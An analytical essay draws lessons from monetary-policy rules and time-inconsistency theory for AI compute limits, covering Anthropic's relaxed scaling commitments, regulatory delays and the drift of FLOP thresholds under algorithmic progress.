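New Zealand adopted a target for inflation itself in 1990, and Canada, the United Kingdom and Sweden followed within three years. Since the end of 1999, Switzerland's central bank has aimed to keep inflation below 2%, using three-year forecasts. Central banks still watch the money supply as one of many indicators.

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, proposed a different kind of rule in 1993. It sets the central bank's interest rate directly:

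i = 2 + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's normal capacity. The first 2 is Taylor's assumption about the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second is the inflation target. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above capacity, the rate should be 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. If inflation rises to 5% and output stays the same, the rate should be 9%. The rate rises by more than inflation, which makes borrowing more expensive in real terms and slows the economy.

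The formula contains neither money nor velocity. It fixes in advance how the bank will respond to events, whereas Milton Friedman's rule fixed a path for the money supply regardless of events. But the formula gives the wrong interest rate if its inputs are wrong. The Bundesbank greatly overestimated the depth of the 1975 recession, according to Beyer and colleagues. An official who puts output 5% below capacity when it is 2% below would set Taylor's interest rate 1.5 percentage points too low. Central banks have used the formula as a guide without binding themselves to it.

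### Which lessons apply to compute

A growth-rate rule for compute needs a predictable link between the quantity it counts and the effect it is meant to control. Algorithmic progress affects that link much as velocity affected the equivalent link for money. In Switzerland the change was slow. The Swiss first thought their monetary base should grow by 2% to 3% a year in the long run, found that this was too much, and gradually cut the rate to below 2%. The Americans faced a break that reversed a long trend within a few years, and nobody could say at the time whether it would last. Revising the permitted growth rate every year would be enough for a slow change like the Swiss one, but not for a break like the American one.

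Whoever runs the rule also needs the power to change its definitions. The Fed could redefine M1 when banks invented new accounts, though each change made the old targets harder to interpret. The compute thresholds in California and New York leave such changes to legislators, who can be slow. Congress, for example, kept its money-target requirement for years after the Fed had stopped using the targets.

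A rule can survive exceptions if the authority names them beforehand, as the Swiss did. But Friedman and Kuttner warn that rule makers tend to prepare for the kinds of trouble they have recently seen. The Swiss wrote their exception for currency crises just after living through one. The Fed had no comparable experience that could have prepared it for the NOW account.

Some of this history applies only to money. Milton Friedman's argument about delays matters little for a cap on training runs, because a cap limits a run before it happens, while an interest-rate change takes a year to work through the economy. Money targets also had to be neither too high nor too low, since too little money causes a recession. An overly strict compute cap has drawbacks, but it would not normally shrink the whole economy.

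Missed monetary targets were also easier to correct than excess AI compute would be. A central bank that creates too much money one year can create less the next, which is how the Bundesbank could miss almost half its targets without losing control of prices. An AI company that exceeds its allowance keeps the model it trained, so the monetary record is no reason to be relaxed about overshooting. It is also a poor guide to enforcement, because no bank broke the law when the money supply grew too fast.

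Central banks could give up their money targets because they could measure inflation, which was what they cared about. Statistical offices publish the figure every month, and officials who disagree about policy mostly accept it. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that no comparable measure exists for the danger of AI models, so an authority that abandoned a compute rule in 2027 would have to rely on much rougher estimates.

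## Why are limits relaxed when they begin to bind?

The Fed stopped using its money targets after the link between money and prices broke down. Governments also give up limits that still work, because keeping them has become burdensome. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. People who expect this don't believe the announcement, and they may then act in ways that make the limits even harder to keep.

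### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people did, it would build dams and levees to protect them. If people believed that the government would never build the dams, they would live somewhere else. They know that it will, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. It makes a sensible choice at each step and ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

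Their general version has two periods. The government sets a policy p1 and then p2, the public makes decisions x1 and then x2, and everyone agrees on a measure of how well society does:

S(x1, x2, p1, p2)

In the first period, people choose x1 based partly on what they expect p2 to be. By the second period x1 is already fixed, so an official who wants the best result from then on chooses p2 without considering how expectations of it affected x1. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if officials choose it this way in every period. Such a policy is best overall only if expectations of p2 had no effect on x1, or if x1 made no difference to society.

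Milton Friedman wanted a rule because officials know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules holds even if officials know everything, share the public's aims and consider the whole future. When officials make a decision, nothing makes them take into account how people's expectations of it affected earlier choices.

Governments do sometimes keep such promises. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but few people would propose cancelling patents case by case, because inventors would stop investing. Kydland and Prescott observe that economists treat patents as a choice between rules and ask how long protection should last. They wanted governments to think about inflation in the same way.

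### Barro and Gordon's inflation model

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give the central bank a cost for each year:

z = (a/2) × π² − b × (π − πe)

Here π is inflation and πe is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages or bought government bonds. The first term is the harm from inflation, which rises faster as inflation gets higher. The second is the benefit of inflation above what people expected, which lowers unemployment for a while and reduces the real value of the government's debts. The weights a and b show how much each effect matters.

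Suppose a is 1 and b is 4. A bank that takes people's expectations as given will raise inflation until another point does as much harm as good, which happens at b/a, or 4%. But the public can do the same calculation and will expect 4%, so the inflation surprises no one. The economy then has the harm of 4% inflation with no more jobs than it would have had with stable prices.

| What the bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
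| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Promises zero, then breaks the promise | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| Decides freely each year, as everyone expects | 4% | 4% | 8 |

The bank does best by breaking its promise, since a negative cost is a gain. This makes its promise hard to believe, and a bank that nobody believes gets the result in the last row.

### What a reputation can support

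Barro and Gordon then ask whether the bank's reputation could replace a binding rule. They assume that if the bank breaks its promise, people expect 4% inflation the following year and trust the bank again the year after. If the bank promises zero inflation, it gains 8 this year by breaking the promise and loses 8 next year. Because the bank cares somewhat less about next year than about this one, the gain outweighs the loss, and nobody should believe the promise.

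The bank can credibly promise a little inflation, however. The lowest rate it can promise is

π* = (b/a) × (1 − q) / (1 + q)

where q is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If q is 0.6, the answer is 1%. At that rate, breaking the promise gains 4.5 this year and costs 7.5 next year, which is also worth 4.5 after multiplying by 0.6. An official who doesn't care about next year has a q of zero and can't credibly promise anything below 4%.

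Two of the model's assumptions matter for compute. The first is that the public's distrust lasts exactly one year. A longer memory would support a stricter promise, but Barro and Gordon found no satisfactory way to determine how long the distrust should last. The second is that the relationship has no known end. If everyone knew the final year, the bank would break its promise then because it would have no future reputation to protect. People would expect this, so the bank would gain nothing by keeping its promise the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the bank would never keep its promise.

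If surprise inflation is unusually valuable in some years, such as wartime, the best promise allows higher inflation in those years. In ordinary years, the bank must then keep inflation below what people expect, even if this causes a recession. It accepts this loss when the harm is small so that it has credibility to use in emergencies.

### A data center without a safeguard

This AI version of the flood plain example uses invented numbers. A firm can build a data center for 10 and use it for a training run worth 15 to the firm. A safeguard, such as protection against theft of the model, costs another 3 and works only if the firm builds it in from the start. The public gains 6 from the run but loses 4 in expected harm without the safeguard. A regulator that cares only about the public decides, after the data center is finished, whether to allow the run.

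| What the firm builds | Regulator's decision | Firm's profit | Public's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | none | 0 | 0 |
| Data center with safeguard | allows the run | 2 | 6 |
| Data center without safeguard | allows the run | 5 | 2 |
| Data center without safeguard | refuses the run | −10 | 0 |

The regulator announces that it will refuse any run without the safeguard, but the firm skips the safeguard anyway. Once the unsafe data center is built, the regulator gains 2 by allowing the run and 0 by refusing, so it allows the run. The firm makes 5 instead of 2, and the public gets 2 instead of 6.

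If the regulator could not change its mind, the firm would build the safeguard, because a profit of 2 is better than nothing and much better than losing 10. The public would gain 6, and the regulator would never have to refuse anything. Such a rule would cost the firm 3, so the firm has a good reason to lobby against it.

The threat of refusal can work even if the firm doesn't fully believe it. If the firm thinks a refusal has probability p, it expects to make 5 − 15p without the safeguard, which is less than 2 whenever p is above one in five. A regulator that has refused even a few runs might therefore be credible enough, since a refusal would cost the firm far more than the safeguard does.

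### Which assumptions carry the result

The size of the harm matters most. If the expected harm were above 6, the regulator would refuse the run even without a rule, and the firm would know it. If it were below 3, the safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevents. The promise is therefore both worth making and hard to keep only when the harm is between 3 and 6. The problem can still arise for the most dangerous AI systems, because the regulator acts on an estimate. If the true figure is 7 but expert estimates range from 2 to 12, a regulator under pressure can choose 5. It may also ignore harm to other countries.

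This argument also requires that the data center have no use besides the large training run. Houses on a flood plain are hard to move, but chips barred from a large training run can still serve customers. Suppose serving customers is worth 3 to the public and 8 to the firm. The regulator now does better by refusing to allow the run, and the firm would lose 2 on an unsafe data center, so it builds the safeguard. If serving customers earned the firm more than 12, it would skip the safeguard even if it knew the regulator would refuse.

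The result also assumes that the firm can't add the safeguard later. If it could, the regulator would prefer to delay the run until the firm did so, and the outcome would depend on which of them gave way first.

Finally, the game is played only once. With a series of data centers, if the regulator allows one unsafe run, the next firm learns that it can skip the safeguard too. The public then loses 4 next year, compared with 2 this year if the regulator refuses. A regulator who gives next year's result more than half the weight of this year's would refuse, but an official who expects to leave before the next case has much less reason to.

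### Softening or learning?

Rule makers who relax a limit usually say they have learned something, and sometimes they have. *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't* (Blinder, 2019) quotes Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, who told parliament in 1983, "We didn't abandon M1, M1 abandoned us."

Paul Volcker's decision to drop the Fed's money targets is a less clear-cut case. He wrote in his memoir that the targets had "lashed" the Fed to the mast, which gave it a discipline it had lacked. Blinder writes that by the summer of 1982 the targets were too tight, but also that inflation was coming down. Volcker could drop them without losing his reputation for fighting inflation.

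To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the rule maker would have made the same change if the limit had been years from binding, and whether the new rule could still stop the company that the old one was about to stop.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, also covered training.

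The first softening came as a model neared a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision dated 14 May 2025, which narrowed the security standard for the third level of safeguards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that level as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic may have been right that the old standard was too demanding, but it could have said so at any time in the previous year and a half.

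Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment itself. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Some of the changes fit that explanation. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires risk reports with outside review. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's safety arguments came from that kind of review, so outsiders now know more about the company's risks.

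Unclear thresholds don't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, since it could have kept the pause and defined the thresholds better. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave Business Insider another reason: "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Its example had since spread in part, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. But none of those laws makes a company get permission before it trains a larger model, so a company that paused might still be pausing alone. That might do little for safety, because a less careful company would take the lead, so the argument isn't only an excuse. But it would have been just as true a year earlier, when the commitment didn't restrict the company.

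The new policy replaces the hard stop with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and lets the company decide whether to continue, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). It fails the second check because it couldn't force the halt that the old policy might have required. Anthropic has since published four more versions, the latest in July.

The change also made other companies' promises somewhat less credible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety pledges worthless. OpenAI had already taken a different approach in April 2025, when it wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception makes the pledge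 weaker but more believable, because OpenAI said what might lead it to relax its requirements.

#### Delays in Europe

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

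The Commission had a practical reason to propose a delay, because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Its proposal tied the start date to when the standards and other guidance were ready. That link is some evidence of learning, since officials who only wanted to please companies would not have needed it. But the missing standards were no surprise in November, and companies were pressing for a delay at the same time, so the evidence fits both learning and company pressure.

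The delay did not affect the EU's compute trigger. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on schedule a year later. But those duties do not limit the size of the models developers can train, so keeping to the schedule was a fairly easy test of whether the EU would keep a limit once it binds.

#### The revoked American order

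President Trump campaigned on revoking Executive Order 14110 and did so in January 2025, so the revocation did not reflect learning or retreat by the officials who had made the rule. Few models, if any, had passed the order's 10^26 FLOP trigger, and passing it only required developers to send reports, so there was little pressure to relax a binding limit.

Kydland and Prescott's argument still applies, because they include a change of administration among the things people anticipate. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so companies can rely on one only until the next president takes office. A company planning a data center in 2024 could see that the order might not survive the election.

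### Is a ceiling less credible than a growth cap?

A fixed ceiling seems to require one large decision at a moment everyone can foresee, while a growth cap requires a smaller decision every year. Barro and Gordon's work on reputation supports the growth cap. An authority that refuses a modest excess in the first year shows companies what to expect in the second, and it has a reason to refuse because its reputation will matter in later years. Under a ceiling, the authority gets no such practice. In the earlier example of a 10^28 FLOP ceiling, companies could spend the 17 months before it binds building data centers that make sense only if the ceiling is raised. The authority would then face its first test after companies had already spent billions of dollars, much like the government that finds houses already built on its flood plain.

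But the yearly decisions under a growth cap don't stay small. In the same example, the cap of 58% a year leaves companies increasingly far below the size they want, and by the third year it holds them back more than the ceiling does. Each concession can also look too minor to matter. The Fed weakened its first money targets this way, by repeatedly moving the starting point forward.

Ceilings are also easier for outsiders to monitor than growth caps. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, makes a similar point about monetary policy: a reputation is easier to sustain with an instrument the public can monitor, which gives a fixed exchange rate an advantage over a money-growth target. Outsiders can detect a run far above a ceiling from rough estimates of compute, but under a growth cap the same estimates could lead them to miss a breach or suspect a company that complied.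 Barro and Gordon note that when people can't tell a broken promise from bad luck, they will sometimes punish an authority that kept its word. Long punishments then do too much harm to be worth using, and weaker ones can support only weaker promises.

The idea of a single decision is also a little misleading. After refusing the first run above a ceiling, the authority will soon have to refuse another, so it can build a reputation too, although it has to start with a hard case. A growth cap is probably more credible than a ceiling if inspectors can see the companies' records, and less credible if they can't.

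### Ways to make a promise stick

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argues that society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so people expect lower inflation. But after a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, the banker does too little to protect jobs, and employment varies too much. Rogoff therefore concludes that the extra weight the banker puts on inflation should be large but not unlimited.

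In the data center game, a regulator who counts harm at 1.6 times its true size values the unsafe run at 6 − 6.4 = −0.4 and refuses it. The firm expects this and builds the safeguard. A regulator who counts harm at ten times its true size would also refuse a run with a harm of only 1, even though the public would want it to go ahead.

Such a regulator needs protection from dismissal, which is the main argument for an independent agency. An agency also lasts longer than a minister, so it has more reason to protect its reputation. But it is independent only as long as the government allows. The economist Bennett McCallum argues in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between a government and its central bank only move the inconsistency to the government, which has to enforce the contract and faces the same temptation. Independence also has risks, and *Reflections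 on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* criticizes the time-inconsistency literature for ignoring the risks of giving central bankers as much discretion as possible.

A treaty adds a penalty for relaxing a limit. If allowing the unsafe run also broke a treaty and led another country to lift its own limits, with a loss to the public of more than 2, refusing would become the better choice. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues also gives the United States and China a veto over changes to its thresholds, so neither could relax them alone, but the veto could also block a change justified by new evidence. A treaty also does little if both governments want to relax the limit at the same time, as they might if both feared an economic slump. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so any refusal would do more harm than the zero assumed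 in the game.

Anthropic now asks for coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei commits the company unilaterally only to the embedded evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress come in his second and third steps, which need agreement first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. The unilateral commitment is more modest than the 2023 promise, but Anthropic can keep it whatever its rivals do. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

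The simplest remedy may be to decide earlier. Kydland and Prescott mention that a law against building on the flood plain would have solved the problem. If the regulator had to approve the data center's design before construction, the firm would not yet have spent anything, and refusing an unsafe design would lead it to submit a safe one. A fine would also work. If the firm had to pay more than 3 for skipping the safeguard, it would do better to build it, and the regulator could collect the fine without giving up the benefits of the run. This works only if inspectors can recognise the safeguard, and the firm could still threaten to build in another country.

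### Do officials really behave this way?

Some economists who know central banks well think the theory describes a temptation that officials don't give in to. Alan Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Fed from 1994 to 1996, writes that if the Fed had a policy rule then, nobody told him about it. In *Monetary policy today*, he had already declared the debate about time inconsistency over, though he added that others might disagree. In his 2019 lecture, Blinder also observes that central banks in recent years have had more trouble raising low inflation than lowering high inflation. A bank that was always tempted to create surprise inflation should have the opposite difficulty.

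McCallum's more basic objection is that nothing forces a central bank without a binding rule to choose too much inflation. It can respond to recessions and still aim for low inflation on average, because the two choices are separate. A bank that understands Barro and Gordon's table can see that the temptation leads to the last row and decline to give in to it.

The critics' point is reassuring only if AI regulators work under the conditions that let central banks resist pressure. Voters notice inflation and blame someone for it, and a central bank that lets inflation rise sees it in the figures within months. But a regulator that allows one unsafe training run will usually see nothing bad happen, and may conclude that its decision was right.

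Anthropic's latest decision supports the critics, though. Nine months after the company gave up its commitment to pause, Amodei wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy did not require this. But the company set the terms of the pause and can end it at any time, and the pressure to do so will grow each time a competitor releases a better model.

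## Does the same compute keep buying the same capability?

A compute limit can loosen without anyone changing it, because developers keep finding methods that get more capability out of each FLOP. A ceiling that rules out a dangerous model today may allow an equally dangerous one in a few years. This is measurement drift, and central banks had the same problem when the velocity of money departed from its earlier trend.

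### Effective compute

Researchers combine physical compute and better methods into one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

Effective compute, E, is the product of C, the training compute in FLOP, and A, the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. If a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 takes only 10^25 today, A is 10, and a run of 10^26 FLOP today is worth 10^27 in 2023 terms. E's yearly growth factor is A's growth factor times C's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates this growth for developers who face no limit. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on chips grows by a factor of about 2.5, and methods become about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows about elevenfold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten.

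A rule that counts FLOP controls only C. The table shows how much effective compute grows each year under different rules and rates of improvement in methods.

| Rule | Methods improve 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit (compute grows 5× a year) | 10× | 15× | 50× |
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 3.2× | 4.7× | 16× |
| Fixed ceiling | 2× | 3× | 10× |

With threefold progress a year, effective compute under a fixed ceiling is 243 times as high after five years. Under the growth cap it is about 2,400 times as high, although physical compute has risen only tenfold.

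An authority that wanted to hold effective compute constant would have to cut the ceiling each year to a third of the previous year's level. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10^24 after five years, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. If methods improved tenfold a year, the ceiling would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP over the same period, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about a week. Inspectors would then have to watch very small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

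### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the pretraining of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarizes their finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

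Later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho collects them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and adds his own best guess. The others in the table come from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute for the same capability | Range |
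| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon*, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess), 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals based on the writers' judgment, and the others are 95% statistical intervals. Only Ho's guess is meant to cover all training after pretraining, for which there is little public data.

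Scher's method shows why the estimates vary so much. For a given capability level, he fits a line through the few models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line gives a 16-fold improvement a year, while an average weighted by his own judgment gives 60-fold. Small samples can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

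Other estimates infer progress from a statistical model, and small changes to that model can greatly change the result. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* calculates how much effective compute must have grown to explain the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, then divides that by the growth in physical compute. For example, with invented numbers, if task length grows fourfold a year and rises with the square root of effective compute, effective compute must have grown 16-fold. If physical compute grew fivefold, methods improved 3.2-fold. If task length instead rises with effective compute to the power 0.4, the estimated improvement doubles to 6.4-fold. The paper estimated this power from only two families of models.

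Even the 2024 figure is uncertain. Parker Whitfill criticized its assumption that every company has equally good methods at any one time, and Ho reports that Whitfill thinks the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Several sources put progress at three- or fourfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them, including a guess of about fourfold by Amodei. But they don't all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, estimates how fast it becomes cheaper to run a model that gets a given benchmark score, and doesn't directly measure progress in training.

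Most of these estimates describe how much compute a developer needs to match an existing model. That matters for a trigger aimed at a known danger, but a ceiling is meant to stop the next, stronger model. Copying an existing model's skills with less compute doesn't help anyone exceed it, so progress at the frontier may be slower than these estimates suggest.

### Would progress slow under a limit?

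The arithmetic above treats A and C as independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from one or two ideas that became more useful as training runs grew.

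Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute raised the Transformer's advantage about 2.6 times. If that relationship held at today's scale, a developer whose runs grew fivefold a year would nearly double its advantage every year without any new algorithms. Under a 58% cap on annual growth, the advantage would grow about 21% a year, and under a fixed ceiling it wouldn't grow at all. A ceiling would then slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, so the threefold figure would be too high.

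The evidence for this is thin at frontier scale, because the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP. The largest was about a billion times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing, but suggests that developers with fixed compute might search for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

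Better data is the other likely source of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in algorithms can explain a gain that large. Companies have moved from raw web text to filtered and purpose-made data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. He thinks better data probably explains why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If he is right, a compute ceiling would slow progress less, because a company can spend heavily on data without using many FLOP.

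### What the law counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on how to count training compute. As a general rule, the European Commission asks developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They can calculate it from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For many language models, they can instead multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of training tokens (pieces of words) and by six. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens took about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

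Compute estimates may be off by up to 30%. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by that much in less than three months, so the change in what a given amount of compute can achieve soon matters more than the precision of the estimate.

New York's final AI safety law adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

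| Source of drift | EU guidelines | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | count it | count it |
| Compute spent answering users | don't count it | don't count it |
| Training of a "teacher" model in distillation | don't count it | don't mention it |
| Generating synthetic data | count it unless the data are public | don't mention it |
| Low-precision arithmetic | count every operation equally | make no distinction |

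The EU's compute count also leaves out experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". This is practical because a company couldn't easily assign years of research to one model. But developers find better methods through those experiments, so the count omits much of the compute that raises the capability a model can reach at a given count. The wording could also become awkward as AI systems do more of the research, since it exempts only what humans learn.

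### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Counting only pretraining compute seemed reasonable in 2024. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended it because later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They recognised that training and other improvements after pretraining could add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more compute, but the scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its compute, covered only pretraining.

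Companies then began using far more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. On some benchmarks, this was as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI concentrated on it when building GPT-5, which replaced the larger but weaker GPT-4.5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI could gain more by scaling up this training on a smaller model than by doing another huge pretraining run. A compute ceiling set between the two models would have allowed GPT-5 but banned GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

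The drop in size was temporary. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. GPT-6 Astra came close to that total about a year later, if the New York Times estimate is right. Epoch AI had predicted that larger runs would return once OpenAI learned to use more compute after pretraining.

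Both the EU and California would count GPT-5's reinforcement learning, but their totals can't reflect how much more capability OpenAI got from it than from the same number of FLOP in pretraining. Counting can also be laborious. The technical report *Thomson* (2026), which follows the EU method for a family of language models, lists each reinforcement-learning stage separately and adds the 32 chips that ran another model to grade the answers during each stage.

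### Compute spent on answers

A reasoning model can often answer a hard question better by working on it for longer. If a company sells two versions of one model, and the slower one uses a hundred times more compute per question, a training threshold treats them alike because both have the same training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that regulators who ignore inference risk underestimating what a model can do in practice.

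A rule that covered inference would also loosen over time. *The Price of Progress* estimates that, for openly available models, better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score to about a third each year, after allowing for falling chip prices. Chips also improve at inference faster than their rated speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* (November 2026), the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated compute could therefore do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. If that continued, a limit on the stock of chips, or Aguirre's proposed cap on the speed of running a model, would loosen by a similar amount each year.

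### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP and a student matched it with 3% of that, the student's 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be well under the EU threshold, but a count that included the teacher's compute would exceed the American one. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, so the reduction may be smaller for frontier models. Ho also notes that the student inherits its teacher's skills and doesn't reach new ones, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities more than it advances the frontier.

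Aguirre's proposal counts the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, but the EU guidelines don't. New York's original act treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state dropped that provision when it adopted California's definition.

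If a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples of synthetic training data and trains on the best ten, the EU wants it to count the compute for all 100. If the same samples are publicly available, a developer can leave that compute out, because nobody can reliably tell them from other public text. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and report different totals. As more high-quality synthetic data becomes public, developers will get more capability from the same official count.

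### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips can represent a number with 32, 16, 8 or fewer binary digits (bits). Halving the number of bits makes numbers less accurate but roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The EU counts all these operations equally.

Suppose a company runs 15,000 H100s for 100 days at half their peak speed. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip, so the run takes about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company switches to 8-bit numbers and the speed doubles, the total rises to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American trigger. But the company can process about twice as much data, so the higher count mostly reflects more training. If the less accurate numbers make the model learn a little worse, each FLOP yields slightly less capability, which makes a FLOP limit slightly stricter.

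Lower precision is therefore a bigger problem for caps on how many chips a company owns, because the same 15,000 H100s can then do twice the training.

### Which design drifts more?

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, any FLOP rule is off by a factor of 243 after five years, whether the permitted amount is constant or rising. A growth cap leads to more effective compute than a fixed ceiling because the permitted amount also rises tenfold. If new methods work better at larger scale, the growth cap also makes more of them useful. The fixed ceiling therefore drifts less, but after five years it would still allow a model that would have needed 243 times the limit at the start.

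The drafters of a growth cap could try to allow for algorithmic progress in advance, as Milton Friedman wanted central banks to do with velocity. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the drafters would have to cut physical compute by about 47% a year to let effective compute grow by 58% a year. If they plan for that rate and efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, effective compute after five years is about 400 times what they intended. If efficiency only doubles each year, it is about an eighth of what they intended. The published ranges for algorithmic progress include both rates.

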